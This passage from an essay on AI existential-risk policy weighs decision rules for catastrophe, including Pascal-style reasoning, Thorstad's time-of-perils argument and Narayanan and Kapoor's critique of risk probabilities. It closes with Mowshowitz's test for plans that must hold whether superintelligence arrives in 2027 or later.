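The opposite rule is to act whenever there is any chance of catastrophe. This can look obvious, since a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much consumption a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would give up to avoid this kind of risk. Even with a risk parameter of 1 percent, chosen to match the low estimate of the skeptic Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10 percent every year.

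That result assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, which no real measure does. If a safety program would remove only a hundredth of a 1 percent risk, the planner should pay far less for it. The model shows that the stakes are very high, but it doesn't show that any particular program is worth a tenth of world consumption.

The rule is also hard to use for choosing between measures, because almost every option carries some chance of catastrophe. A pause might prevent a takeover by misaligned AI, but it might also let a less careful government build superintelligence first. Acting on any chance of catastrophe would therefore require both pausing and not pausing.

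Tiny probabilities would also dominate every decision, as in Pascal's wager, even if nobody treated extinction as infinitely bad. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths among people alive today, but about 1,000 expected lives lost if the count includes a trillion future people. Assuming a larger future population raises the figure further. Break-even probabilities don't avoid this problem, since they fall toward zero as the harm grows.

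One answer is to examine how much a measure would change the risk. If the claimed effect is one in a billion, nobody can tell whether the measure would reduce the risk or increase it. Without evidence either way, the possible benefits and harms roughly cancel out, and the decision should rest on ordinary costs.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenges the assumption that high estimates of risk make reducing it astronomically valuable. In a simple version of the argument, humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 20 percent and humanity is sure to survive this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, including this one. Removing this century's risk therefore saves one century on average (0.2 × 5). At a risk of 1 percent, the expected future is about 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk again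 saves one (0.01 × 100). The gain is the same because a higher risk in later centuries shortens the future that could be saved.

His argument is much weaker if superintelligence is a single dangerous step after which the risk would fall sharply, because surviving it could secure a very long future. It also doesn't affect the case based on people alive now. The forecasters in the example give probabilities of at least 3 percent, and rejecting the rule about any chance of catastrophe is no reason to treat a chance of that size as negligible.

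Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they acknowledge that concrete evidence may come too late, but say that governments still have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if the risk is so hard to estimate, critics can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or harmful.

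Narayanan and Kapoor in effect prefer to take only measures with a break-even probability of about zero. That is a sensible place to start, but it would exclude the $1 billion measure in the example, even though the most skeptical forecaster's estimate is three times the break-even probability. To approve that measure, an official only needs to judge whether the chance is above 1 percent, which is much easier than estimating it precisely.

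### Planning for more than one date

In November 2026, Mowshowitz proposed a test for plans. A plan fails the test if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

A plan made up only of six-year research projects fails the first part of the test. A campaign that stakes all its money and credibility on superintelligence arriving in 2027 fails the second. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, the campaign may have no staff left and few people willing to listen. Ord similarly worries that when a forecast names a single year, people tend to treat that year as when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

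Planning only for the most likely date has the same weakness. Ord calculated in March 2026 that the next US presidential term was the most likely one in Kokotajlo's forecast at the time, with a probability of 35 percent. A plan made only for that term would have ignored almost two-thirds of the probability. Later arrival could also mean different leaders, different leading companies and perhaps a different country making the best chips, so plans built around today's politics may not last.

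The test may currently be impossible to pass if taken literally. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. A less demanding version would require a plan to do substantial good in both cases. The late forecaster could also accept this version, though she would spend much less on preparing for 2027.

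The test also makes more sense for a government, a company or a field than for the individuals in them. Ord thinks people should specialize rather than all make the same bet. Someone who can improve security at an AI company this year should do that, and someone rising through a government ministry shouldn't resign because superintelligence might arrive before she has much influence. A foundation could pass the test by paying for both a security team that finishes its work in six months and a training program that takes eight years, although neither project would pass on its own.
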